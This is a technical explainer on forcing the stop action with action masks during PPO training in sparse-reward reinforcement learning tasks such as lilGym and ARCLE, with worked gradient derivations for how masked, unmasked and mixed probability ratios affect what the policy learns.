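# Forcing the stop action during reinforcement learning training, and testing the policy without it

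## Sparse rewards, large action spaces and the stop action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In some tasks the agent builds or searches for something, such as a schedule or a coloured grid, and earns its reward only if it then declares the work finished. It does this by choosing the *stop action*, one of its available actions, which ends the episode and submits the current state for reward.

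When there are thousands of actions, an agent can reach a correct result by chance many times in training but rarely choose stop at that moment. A simple remedy is for the training program to remove every action except stop whenever stopping would earn reward. The agent then collects the reward, and the learning algorithm gets a successful example to learn from. During testing, the agent has to choose stop without this help, and whether it can depends on what the algorithm learned from the forced stops.

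### Policies, values and gradients

At each step the agent is in a *state*, a numerical description of its situation, and picks an *action* from a fixed list. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. An *episode* is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end. Researchers write the set-up as a Markov decision process: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *return* from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards from then on:

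$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the neural network that computes it. The network puts out one unnormalised score per action, the *logit* $l_a$, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(l_a)}{\sum_b \exp(l_b)}$$

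*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a toy example with four actions, each with a logit of 1.0, so softmax assigns each a probability of 0.25.

The *value function* $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus $V(s)$, so a positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state. Neither is known exactly, so a second network, or a second output of the policy network, learns to estimate $V$, and the program uses this estimate to compute advantage estimates $\hat{A}_t$.

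*Policy gradient* methods improve the policy by moving $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. The usual estimate of that direction is an average over the $N$ steps in a batch of experience:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

With a softmax policy, the gradient for the chosen action's logit is one minus that action's probability, multiplied by the advantage. For every other logit, it is minus that action's own probability, multiplied by the advantage. In the toy case, where Huang and Ontañón use the return in place of the advantage, choosing the first action and receiving a return of 1 gives the gradient (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

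Now suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, of which 999 are building actions and one is stop. A *solution state* is any state in which choosing stop would yield positive reward, which here is 1. Stopping anywhere else earns 0, as does building. Before training, the policy is uniform, so every action has a probability of 0.001. If the agent stops in a solution state, and the estimated value there is still near zero, stop's logit gets a push of 0.999 while each of the other 999 gets −0.001. That is about as strong a push as the method can give, but the untrained agent chooses stop on average only once in every 1,000 visits to a solution state.

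### Proximal policy optimisation

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the policy gradient method that matters most here, usually known as PPO. They wanted to make several updates from one batch of experience. Doing that with the basic estimate, they found, often changed the policy so much that it wrecked it. PPO therefore keeps track of how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data, by means of the *probability ratio* $\rho_t$. This is the probability that the new policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to the action recorded at step $t$, divided by the probability that the earlier policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, gave to the same action. The ratio is 1 before the first update. The program then maximises the clipped objective

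$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ c_t \hat{A}_t\right)$$

where $c_t$ is the ratio after clipping. It equals $\rho_t$ as long as that lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits; $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective rises with the ratio up to $1+\epsilon$ and is flat beyond. For an action with a negative advantage, lowering the ratio improves the objective down to $1-\epsilon$ and no further. Taking the minimum means that clipping never hides a change for the worse: if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the full cost still counts.

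Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but doesn't limit the ratio itself. Other samples in the batch affect the same weights and can push the ratio outside the clipping range.

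In the 1,000-action example, clipping removes the incentive to make a rewarded stop more likely once its probability in that state has risen from 0.001 to 0.0012. If every round of training contained such a stop and ended exactly at the clipping limit, the agent would need about 34 rounds to reach a 50% chance of stopping there. Real training can be faster or slower, but the example shows that PPO relies on seeing the same success many times.

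The advantage estimates come from one-step errors in the value function. Schulman and colleagues write

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors get. After a stop there is no next state, so the advantage of a correct stop is simply $1 - V(s)$. The value network learns by reducing its squared error against the observed returns or an estimate of them. Many implementations also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent goes on exploring.

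### Reaching a solution and stopping there

A reward is *sparse* when the agent seldom gets it. Vastola and Rajan distinguish two kinds of sparsity that people often treat as one in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026). Sparsity is spatial when few actions yield high reward, and temporal when reward arrives only after a long sequence of actions. The 1,000-action example has both kinds.

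Vastola and Rajan mathematically solved a small model in which an agent steers towards a target in a space of $D$ dimensions and earns most of its reward for ending up close to it. Learning time grows exponentially with $D$, and also with the initial error when the agent starts far from the target, but it does not grow with the number of steps in the episode. Temporal sparsity only adds a later, fairly short phase in which the agent straightens its path. Their agent chooses continuous velocities by a linear rule, so the exponential growth may not hold for a list of 1,000 separate actions. The mechanism probably does carry over, because the signal far from the target is so faint that updates barely improve the policy.

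The same problem occurs with language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to repair. The training method compares several attempts at the same bug, and the gradient is zero when all of them score zero, which happened in nearly every group of attempts. Training was stable, but the mean reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146, when only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

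When there is a stop action, the agent must enter a solution state and then choose stop there to earn a reward. The *reach rate* is the share of episodes that enter a solution state at least once. The *unmasked policy* is the network's action probabilities without any masking or forcing, and the *stop rate* is the probability that this policy chooses stop in a solution state. In the example, the stop rate before training is 0.001. If one episode in 100 enters a solution state, and does so only once, about one episode in 100,000 earns a reward. Forcing the stop would raise this to one in 100.

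An agent that builds the right thing and then keeps building gets a return of 0, the same as an agent that builds nonsense. Stopping too early is a minor problem by comparison, because the untrained policy goes 20 steps without choosing stop 98% of the time, so most episodes run until they hit a step limit. The gap between reaching the answer and stopping there can persist after training. In *Diffusion-Based Offline RL for Improved Decision-Making in Augmented ARC Task*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with a method other than PPO. It reached the answer in over 90% of test cases but submitted it in about 77%.

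### A real case: puzzles on a grid

The task in that last experiment comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that links them, and applies it to a new input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

*ARCLE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns these puzzles into a reinforcement learning environment. The agent edits a grid one action at a time. Each action combines a selection of cells with one of 35 operations, such as colouring, flood-filling, rotating or pasting. One of the 35 operations is Submit. The built-in reward is 1 when the agent submits a grid that matches the answer in every cell, and 0 if any cell is wrong.

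The number of actions depends on which selections the environment allows. An $n$ by $n$ grid contains $(n(n+1)/2)^2$ different rectangles, which gives the following counts:

| Grid | Selection | Operations | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | any set of cells | 35 | about 3 × 10²⁷² |
| 30 × 30 | a rectangle | 35 | 7,567,875 |
| 5 × 5 | a rectangle | 10 colours | 2,250 |

A large action space does not by itself make stopping rare. Submit has the same effect whichever rectangle it is paired with, because it always checks the whole grid. A policy that chose uniformly among all 7.6 million pairs would therefore submit once every 35 steps on average. In the 1,000-action example, stop is only one of the 1,000 actions, so the second hurdle is higher.

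Submit also differs from a strict stop action because a wrong submission need not end the episode. Submissions are unlimited by default, according to the changelog of the *ARCLE* software package. The changelog also lists a bug fix in version 0.2.2 that restricted the reward to submitted grids. Before that fix, an agent could presumably earn the reward by reaching the correct grid without submitting it.

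In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested PPO on a far easier problem. They showed the agent the answer and used grids no larger than 5 by 5. They kept only the ten colouring operations, with rectangular selections, so there was no Submit action. They also replaced the sparse reward with a dense one, a penalty after each action proportional to the share of cells still wrong. Even so, PPO without further additions learned nothing when the starting grid and the target were random.

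Adding *auxiliary losses*, extra prediction tasks that help a network learn a useful internal representation of its situation, made training work. The network had to predict the previous reward, the current reward and the next state. With all three losses, three of four agents exceeded a 95% success rate. The losses helped less on small grids from actual ARC puzzles. Two policy designs that let the selection depend on the operation also outperformed one that picked the two independently. This makes sense, since the right cells to select usually change with the color being painted.

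In that setting, a few thousand actions were enough to make plain PPO fail, even though the reward was dense and the answer was visible. The experiments did not test the second difficulty.

*JaxARC* (Aadam, Verma and Abdel-Mottaleb, 2026), released in January 2026, runs between 38 and 5,439 times as fast as ARCLE with the same number of environments in parallel, and peaks at 790 million steps a second on a single H100 graphics processor. The paper reports speeds but no trained agents. Its reward combines a bonus for submitting a perfect grid, a small penalty for each step, a penalty for submitting an unsolved grid and, during training only, a reward for making the grid more similar to the answer. The penalty for unsolved grids could hinder early learning. Nearly all of an untrained agent's submissions are wrong, so the penalty would lower the probability of Submit before the agent had ever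 earned the bonus.

### Action masks

An *action mask* is a state-dependent rule that sets the probability of some actions to zero before the agent samples one. It is usually used to exclude invalid moves. In Huang and Ontañón's example, the video game Dota 2 has a full list of 1,837,080 actions, and buying an item is invalid whenever the player lacks the gold. The program replaces the logits of the excluded actions with minus infinity, or a large negative number such as −10⁸, and applies softmax as before, so the remaining actions share all the probability. If the third of the four actions in the toy case is invalid, the other three have a probability of one third each. Choosing the first action then gives a gradient of (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), which is zero for the excluded logit. Some versions are softer. In *VAM* (2026), a method for training language models that its developers tried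 on chess, the model can still pick an action outside the mask, but doing so ends the attempt and incurs a fixed penalty.

A *forced-stop mask* is an action mask that leaves only the stop action available in solution states and doesn't affect the policy in other states. It works like a mask for invalid moves, but the actions it removes are legal, since the agent could otherwise take any of the 999 building actions in a solution state. The rules of the game are enough to exclude invalid moves, but forcing a stop requires a *reward check*, which tests, before the agent acts, whether stopping now would earn reward. In ARCLE, that would mean comparing the grid with the hidden answer at every step. This is easy in training, where the answer is available, but impossible on a new puzzle whose answer nobody has.

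In the closest published work, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) suggest that masks can enforce good actions. To their knowledge, earlier work had used masks only to block invalid ones. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* describes the strictest version, which allows only optimal actions in states where these are known, and every action elsewhere. The forced-stop mask in the 1,000-action example is a special case of this, because an episode can never return more than 1 and no plan beats taking that reward immediately. The argument fails if some solution states give larger rewards than others. The mask would then make the agent stop at the first positive reward it found, and Stappert and colleagues warn that overly restrictive masks can make the policy worse. No published study seems to isolate the forced-stop mask with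 PPO, so the evidence has to come from related work like this and from working through the equations.

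## Forcing the stop action while collecting experience

Wu, Brantley and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents with and without the forced-stop mask, which they call "stop forcing", in their benchmark *lilGym*. A single command-line option turns it on in the public training code, *lilgym baselines*.

### The procedure

The forced-stop mask operates while PPO is collecting a batch of experience:

```
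for each step of the batch:
    s      ← current state
    solved ← reward_check(s)        # would stopping now earn reward?
    if solved:  mask ← only stop allowed
    else:       mask ← every action allowed
    probs  ← softmax(logits(s), with masked logits set to −10⁸)
    a      ← sample from probs
    r, s', done ← environment.step(a)
    store (s, a, r, done, mask, probability of a, V(s))
    if done:  start a new episode
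```

The check also covers the first state of an episode, which may already be a solution. The stop action remains available in states that are not solutions, so the agent can still stop in the wrong place.

The program stores the mask because PPO later recomputes the probability of each recorded action, and that probability depends on which actions count as available. *PGFS++* (Zhang, James and colleagues, 2026), a system that improves molecules through simulated chemical reactions, keeps a mask with every transition so that the probability ratio compares the old and new policies over the same set of actions. Wu and colleagues seem to have used the unmasked probabilities, since they had to cap the ratio to keep very unlikely forced actions from producing enormous values. The choice between masked and unmasked probabilities determines what the network learns from a forced stop.

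### What the reward check costs and reveals

Forcing the stop action requires the program to evaluate the agent's work at every step, instead of only once per episode when the agent stops.

In lilGym, forcing the stop action added only a little running time. The agent gets a sentence about coloured shapes and an image, and adds or removes shapes until the sentence is true of the image (or, in some tasks, false). Many images can satisfy the same sentence, so comparing the image with a stored answer isn't enough to check success. Wu and colleagues paid freelancers to write, for each sentence, a short Python program that tests whether it is true of an image. They collected 2,666 programs for $3,756, or about $1.41 each. The benchmark already needed these programs for its ordinary reward, so forcing the stop action didn't add to that cost. The extra running time was small because episodes last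 at most 12 steps.

Checking would take longer if each check meant running a software project's whole test suite or making a laboratory measurement. Masks for invalid actions are often easier to compute, because a program can work them out in advance. Zhang and colleagues took roughly ten minutes on one processor to compute which of about 118,000 building blocks fit each of 87 reaction templates, and they could reuse the result in every later training run.

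The check also has to agree with the reward function. If it misses some solution states, the agent only loses a few chances to learn. But if it accepts states that the reward function rejects, the program forces stops that earn nothing or incur a penalty, and the network learns from those too.

At each step, the check determines whether the current state is a solution. The network never receives this result as an input. The result affects learning only through the recorded experience, which now contains the state, a stop action and a reward. The network can therefore learn to stop without forcing only if its observations distinguish solution states from other states. In lilGym, the sentence and the image are enough in principle. If the observations gave no information about the target, forcing would still produce many rewarded episodes in training, but the agent would have no way to recognise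 a solution without it.

### How much exploration forcing saves

Take the agent with 1,000 actions again, with a harder task, so that only one episode in 10,000 enters a solution state, and does so once. Write $p$ for the reach rate and $q$ for the stop rate. The chance that an episode earns a reward is $pq$ without forcing and $p$ with it, so the expected number of episodes until the first reward is

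$$\frac{1}{pq} = \frac{1}{0.0001 \times 0.001} = 10{,}000{,}000 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{p} = 10{,}000$$

Both figures are averages, and individual runs vary widely by chance. With forcing, about 37% of training runs would have received no reward after 10,000 episodes, and 5% would have none after 30,000.

Forcing multiplies the number of rewards by $1/q$, so it helps less as the policy learns to stop. At a stop rate of 50%, it only doubles them. It also helps less if the agent tends to stay in solution states. If the untrained policy spent twenty consecutive steps in such states, it would have a 2% chance of stopping in one of them, and forcing would multiply the rewards by about 50. In ARCLE, where a uniform policy submits about once in 35 steps, forcing would multiply the rewards by at most 35.

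Forcing the stop action does not directly help the agent reach a solution state. The mask activates only when the agent is in one, so until then training is the same with or without forcing. If the reach rate is zero, forcing cannot raise it, and the first solution has to come from ordinary exploration or some other aid. Once rewards start to arrive, forcing can raise the reach rate indirectly, because the advantage estimates assign some of the credit to the earlier building actions.

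### Precedents in object detection

Using known rewards to steer exploration towards a stop predates PPO. In *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Caicedo and Lazebnik (2015) trained an agent to find objects in photographs by adjusting a rectangular box. Eight actions moved, resized or reshaped the box, and a ninth, the *trigger*, declared the object found. They measured success by *intersection over union*, the area the box shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A change to the box earned +1 if it increased this ratio and −1 otherwise. The trigger earned +3 if the ratio was at least 0.6 and −3 otherwise.

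The true boxes are known in training, so the program can compute which actions would earn a positive reward. When the agent explored, Caicedo and Lazebnik had it pick at random among those actions, or among all nine if none qualified. The share of exploratory steps fell from 100% to 10% over the first five passes through the training images and stayed there for the remaining ten.

When the box is well placed, this rule allows the trigger but doesn't force it as long as other moves would still improve the overlap. Once no move would, the trigger is the only candidate left, and the rule amounts to a forced stop. The rule also guides the agent towards the object, which a forced-stop mask can't do.

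At test time, the agent's triggers were still good without this guidance. Its mean average precision (a standard detection score, out of 100) was 43.9 when counting only the boxes on which it triggered, compared with 46.1 when counting all the boxes it had looked at. Caicedo and Lazebnik don't report results for an agent trained with ordinary random exploration, so we can't tell how much the guidance contributed. *Integrating Saliency Ranking and Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Object Detection* (2024) still uses the rule.

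Actual forcing appears a year after the original, in *Hierarchical Object Detection with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellver Bueno, Marqués and colleagues, 2016). Their agent had five actions that zoom into part of the current region and one that ends the search. In training, they forced the terminal action whenever the region's overlap with the object exceeded 0.5, the same threshold as for the reward. They say that the terminal action could be difficult to learn from random choices and that forcing it speeds up training, but they don't report a run without forcing. An agent choosing at random among the six actions would end the search on one visit in six, so forcing made the terminal action at most six times as frequent per visit.

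The experiment also shows that many objects have no solution state in which to force the stop action. More than half of the objects fit none of the regions that repeated zooming can produce, so even a search guided by the true boxes found fewer than half of them.

Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and can learn from an action no matter how the program chose it. PPO assumes that its own policy chose the actions, so forcing the stop action causes a problem for PPO that these two agents didn't have.

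### The direct test with PPO

Wu and colleagues compared plain PPO with PPO plus forcing on four versions of their task. In the two TOWER versions, the agent stacks squares in three places and has 13 actions. In the two SCATTER versions, it puts various shapes on a 19 by 5 grid and has 2,661 actions. In SCRATCH tasks, the agent starts from an empty image and must make the sentence true, while in FLIPIT tasks it starts from an existing image and must reverse the sentence's truth value. A correct stop earns +1. A wrong stop, an invalid action or running out of steps earns -1, and long episodes receive a small additional penalty.

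They tried three networks. C+BERT joins a small image network to a pre-trained language model, while ViLT and the larger FLAVA were pre-trained on images and text together. They ran every test without the mask. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, with plain PPO first and forcing second. The C+BERT and ViLT figures are from the first version of the paper, and the FLAVA figures are from a single run.

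| Task | Actions | C+BERT | ViLT | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOWER-SCRATCH | 13 | 63.3 → 78.7 | 76.5 → 82.4 | 65.4 → 76.2 |
| TOWER-FLIPIT | 13 | 34.8 → 26.8 | 65.8 → 62.9 | 58.8 → 58.2 |
| SCATTER-SCRATCH | 2,661 | 48.4 → 74.8 | 41.3 → 71.0 | 15.5 → 27.1 |
| SCATTER-FLIPIT | 2,661 | 0.0 → 8.5 | 6.1 → 30.0 | 0.7 → 6.9 |

Forcing the stop action helped all three networks on both SCATTER tasks, often by a lot, and the agents kept the benefit when they had to stop on their own. The size of the benefit is less certain. In the final version of the paper, forcing raises ViLT's score on SCATTER-FLIPIT from 16.8% with plain PPO to 30.1%. Between versions, the score with forcing barely changed while the plain PPO score nearly tripled, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on how well plain PPO happens to do.

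On TOWER-FLIPIT, forcing made all three networks slightly or clearly worse. Wu and colleagues found that more episodes ended without a stop after training with forcing, often because the agent was stuck in a loop of adding and removing squares. The forced stops may have taught the networks too little about stopping by themselves, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains on SCATTER to the large number of actions, which makes a rewarded stop rare, but this can't fully explain them. Their policy first picks an action type (stop, add or remove) and then the details, so an untrained network that gave the three types similar probabilities would stop about every third step. Yet they report that forced actions often had a very low probability. Training must have lowered the probability of stopping, most likely through the penalty for wrong stops, which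 an agent on a hard task incurs nearly every time it tries to stop.

### Weaker and stronger kinds of forcing

The program can force the stop action with probability $f$ on each visit to a solution state and otherwise let the policy choose. The chance of a rewarded stop on each visit is then $f + (1-f)q$. In the running example, $f = 0.1$ reduces the expected wait for a first reward a hundredfold, to about 100,000 episodes. The agent still experiences the consequences of its own choices on nine visits in ten.

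The forcing can also fade out, with $f$ falling from 1 to 0 during training. But it may fade out before it has any effect. If the program forced every stop for the first 5,000 episodes and none after that, only 39% of runs would include even one forced stop. No published work seems to have tried either version with a stop action. The closest example is Caicedo and Lazebnik's training, in which the share of guided exploratory steps shrank but never reached zero.

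A more drastic but common alternative is to drop the stop action and let the environment end the episode on success. BabyAI, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent follows written instructions, works this way, according to *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020). The agent's path to the solution and its reward are the same as with a forced stop. But the reward is now given for the last building action, and the training data contain no stop actions, so the policy cannot learn from them when to finish.

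*Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes training a robot to choose a terminate action itself, whereas earlier work had let the simulator stop it at the goal. A real robot that relied on automatic stopping would need a separate system to detect the goal, and a failure could then come from either system. The imitation learning experiments used a learned stop for a different reason. Their agents learned from expert demonstrations with no reward from the environment, so the program had no success signal to act on. The researchers added a Done action to the end of every demonstration and found that training was much faster when agents could end their own episodes than when every episode ran to the step limit.

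| In solution states during training | Expected episodes to first reward | Stops recorded there |
|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 10 million | only those the policy chooses |
| Forcing with probability 0.1 | about 100,000 | mostly forced at first |
| Forcing that fades out | 10,000, if the fade starts late enough | forced early, chosen later |
| Always forcing | 10,000 | all forced |
| Environment ends the episode | 10,000 | none |

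There is also a way to use the reward check without overriding the agent. *MOON* (2026), a method for training agents that navigate by written directions, relies on the fact that a stop ends the episode, so the program can calculate exactly what stopping at any point would have earned. Let $R^{\text{stop}}$ be that amount, $R$ the return that the episode actually got, and $q$ the probability of stopping at that point. The method then uses

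$$\Delta = R^{\text{stop}} - R, \qquad A^{\text{stop}} = (1-q)\,\Delta, \qquad A^{\text{continue}} = -q\,\Delta$$

The two advantages sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities, as they should. Suppose the 1,000-action agent passes through a solution state, carries on building and ends with nothing. Then $\Delta$ is 1, stop gets an advantage of 0.999, and continuing gets −0.001. The network receives almost the full signal in favour of stopping, although the agent never stopped. If stopping would have earned less than the agent went on to earn, $\Delta$ is negative and the same formula discourages the stop. A forced-stop mask can't discourage stopping in this way, because it only acts in solution states. This method also requires a reward check at every decision.

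Several techniques with similar names work differently. In navigation research, an "oracle stop" is usually used in testing, not training. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) uses one to measure how much bad stopping decisions hurt its agent. One trained agent's success rate rises from 53.6% to 72.5% when the oracle decides when to stop. *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) forces the stop only after training, using a fixed rule that overrides the robot's action when the camera image matches the goal image closely enough. *ESPO* (2026), short for Early-Stopping Proximal Policy Optimization, cuts off failing attempts. Apart from lilGym, no published work under these or related names seems to combine PPO with forced stops in solution states during training.

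### When the agent stops too early

An agent can also favor the stop action too much. In *PGFS++*, the agent starts from a molecule and repeatedly chooses either a reaction template or the stop action. For most templates, it then chooses a second ingredient to react with the molecule. An invalid reaction carries a penalty of 1. A compatibility mask normally removes ingredients that don't fit the chosen template, typically leaving about 1,000 of the 118,000.

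Zhang and colleagues removed that mask and retrained the agent to improve a drug-likeness score that runs from 0 to 1. The new policy learned to stop before making any reaction, so the average improvement was exactly zero. With the mask, the agent made 1.71 reactions on average and improved the score by 0.229. For a typical template, fewer than 1% of random ingredients would be compatible, so an untrained agent that tries a reaction can expect to lose nearly a full point, while stopping carries no penalty. Stopping at once was therefore a sensible response to the difficulty of choosing compatible ingredients. When Zhang and colleagues also removed the stop action, the agent made 3.93 reactions per episode and the score fell by 0.080 on average. Both results without the mask come from single runs, but the contrast with the masked result is large.

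Some lilGym agents also stopped immediately. Wu and colleagues examined 50 failures of the C+BERT network on SCATTER-FLIPIT, where plain PPO had solved nothing, and about 19 were immediate stops. When every course of action ends in the same penalty, stopping immediately at least keeps the episode short.

Raising the reward for stopping is a risky way to fix an agent that stops too late, because it can make the agent stop too early. Samiei and Li (2022), in *Object Detection with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt both object detection agents and found that on some images the zooming agent failed to trigger in time and kept shrinking its region until it ran out of steps. When they raised the trigger reward from 3 to 6 and then to 10, the agent tended to trigger in the very first steps, and the average overlap with the true box fell from 0.40 to 0.21 and 0.23, respectively. A larger reward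 encourages the agent to gamble on stopping in every state, whereas a forced-stop mask intervenes only where stopping is right.

Forcing would not have suited the molecule task, however, because the agent would have had to stop at the first small improvement. In tasks where all solutions give the same reward, forcing does weaken the incentive to stop early, because the agent receives the full reward every time it reaches a solution in training. Suppose that each building action in the 1,000-action example carried a penalty of 0.01, a typical attempt took 20 of them, and stopping at once earned 0. Without forcing, building would have a negative average return even if every attempt passed through a solution state, since the untrained policy would collect the reward of 1 only once in 1,000 visits. With forcing, building breaks even when 20% of attempts reach a solution. Below that rate, the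 agent still does better by stopping immediately.

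## What the PPO update learns from a forced stop

In a completed batch, a forced stop is one record among thousands. It contains a solution state, the stop action, a reward of 1 and a mask that excluded every other action. PPO multiplies each record's advantage by a probability ratio, which could plausibly be coded in three ways for a forced stop. If the unmasked policy stops only once in 1,000 visits, this choice determines whether the update pushes the network strongly towards stopping, a thousand times more weakly, or not at all.

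### Three ways to code the ratio

For one solution state, let $q_{\text{old}}$ be the unmasked policy's probability of stopping when the program collected the batch, here 0.001. Let $q$ be the same probability during the update, and let $A$ be the advantage of the forced stop.

- The *masked ratio* applies the mask in both the numerator and the denominator.
- The *unmasked ratio* ignores the mask in both, which gives $q/q_{\text{old}}$.
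- The *mixed ratio* applies the mask only in the denominator. It divides $q$ by the probability with which the program really chose stop, which was 1.

No published study seems to compare the three for forced stops, but the gradients follow from the softmax formula. The derivative of $q$ with respect to the stop logit is $q(1-q)$, so before any clipping the push on that logit is:

$$\text{masked: } A\,\frac{\partial}{\partial l_{\text{stop}}}\left(\frac{1}{1}\right) = 0$$

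$$\text{unmasked: } A\,\frac{q(1-q)}{q_{\text{old}}} = 0.999A \ \text{ at the first update}$$

$$\text{mixed: } A\,\frac{q(1-q)}{1} \approx 0.001A$$

The masked ratio gives zero gradient because softmax over a single remaining action is $\exp(l_{\text{stop}})/\exp(l_{\text{stop}})$, which equals 1 whatever the logit is. The policy therefore never learns from this record to stop here. The agent chose the earlier building actions itself, so their ratios are the ordinary ones, and the reward from the forced stop raises their advantages. An agent trained this way can become very good at reaching solutions while its stop rate stays the same. For the policy update, using the masked ratio is equivalent to letting the environment end the episode on success.

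With the unmasked ratio, the push equals the gradient of $A \log q$. This is the same gradient the network would follow if it were learning to imitate a "stop here" label on that state, with $A$ as the weight. A small $q$ does not weaken the push, which is still 0.999999$A$ at a stop rate of one in a million.

A literal reading of the PPO formula gives the mixed ratio. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), for example, divides by the action's probability under the policy that generated the data, which is 1 for a forced stop. Forcing makes recorded stops 1,000 times as common, but the mixed ratio gives each one a thousandth of the weight, so the average push stays the same. An unforced visit produces a stop with probability 0.001, and that stop gives a push of 0.999$A$, so the average is 0.000999$A$ per visit, the same as for a forced visit. For a given advantage, then, forcing with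 the mixed ratio doesn't speed up learning to stop on average, but it makes that learning much less erratic, because a small push on every visit replaces a large push on about one visit in a thousand.

Even as a correction, the mixed ratio is incomplete, because reweighting can recover the unmasked policy's gradient only if the program sometimes takes every action the policy might take. Under a forced-stop mask, the program never takes any of the other 999 actions. Forcing the stop with a probability of 0.1 would fix this. Stop would then have a true sampling probability of about 0.101 and a ratio of about 0.0099, and the visits without a forced stop would show what happens when the agent carries on.

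The size of $A$ can also change before the update. Huang and Ontañón used an implementation that subtracts the batch average from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. If one forced stop in a batch of 2,048 steps has an advantage of 1 and every other step has an advantage of 0, the stop's rescaled advantage is about 45. This raises the mixed push from 0.001 to about 0.045 and leaves the masked push at zero.

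### Why the usual rule for masks removes the lesson

The masked ratio is the standard choice, and it is correct for most masks. Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed through the mask is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. A mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's weights, as the policy gradient theorem requires.

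Under a forced stop, the masked policy stops with probability 1 in every solution state. Its expected return therefore doesn't depend on the stop logits there, and the correct derivative with respect to them is zero. A test without the forced stop runs the unmasked policy, which the proof doesn't cover and whose return in those states depends almost entirely on the stop logit.

Later papers sometimes apply the result more broadly. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) cites it to support the claim that a masked policy "will not disrupt the training process". That claim is reasonable if the mask stays on permanently, but the result doesn't support it for a policy that has to work without the mask.

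Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations*, spell out the rule for PPO. Their agent hands out indivisible goods one at a time, and a mask removes any recipient whose choice would break a fairness condition: nobody may still envy another's bundle after the removal of one suitable item from it. Like PGFS++, their program reuses the stored mask during the update, and they show what goes wrong otherwise. If $Z$ is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed actions, the masked probability of an allowed action is its unmasked probability divided by $Z$, and so

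$$\rho^{\text{masked}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \cdot \frac{Z_{\text{old}}}{Z}$$

In the toy case, four actions each have probability 0.25 and the third is invalid. Suppose an update lowers the third to 0.10 and raises the others to 0.30. The unmasked ratio for the first action is then 1.2, a typical clipping limit, even though the agent still picks each of the three valid actions a third of the time. $Z$ has gone from 0.75 to 0.90, so the masked ratio is $1.2 \times 0.75/0.90 = 1$, which correctly reflects the agent's unchanged behaviour.

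Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two ratios are equal because the chosen action is always an allowed one. The toy case shows that they differ whenever $Z$ changes. A forced stop is the extreme case. Stop is the only allowed action, so $Z = q$ and the formula becomes $(q/q_{\text{old}}) \times (q_{\text{old}}/q) = 1$, however much the network has changed $q$.

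The fair allocation task also has forced actions, but the cancellation is harmless there because the mask stays in place when the trained agent is used. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, two recipients share goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Once one recipient has the first good, giving the same recipient the second would break the fairness condition, so the mask leaves a single choice. The network therefore learns nothing about who should get the second good. A forced-stop mask is removed after training, so the network then has to make a decision it has not been trained to make.

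The same gap affects the strictest masks of Stappert and colleagues, which leave only actions known to be optimal. They say the mask becomes part of the learning process because the gradient passes through the masked probabilities. The network learns to choose among the optimal actions when several remain, but when only one remains, the adjusted gradient is zero and the network doesn't learn the human knowledge used to build the mask.

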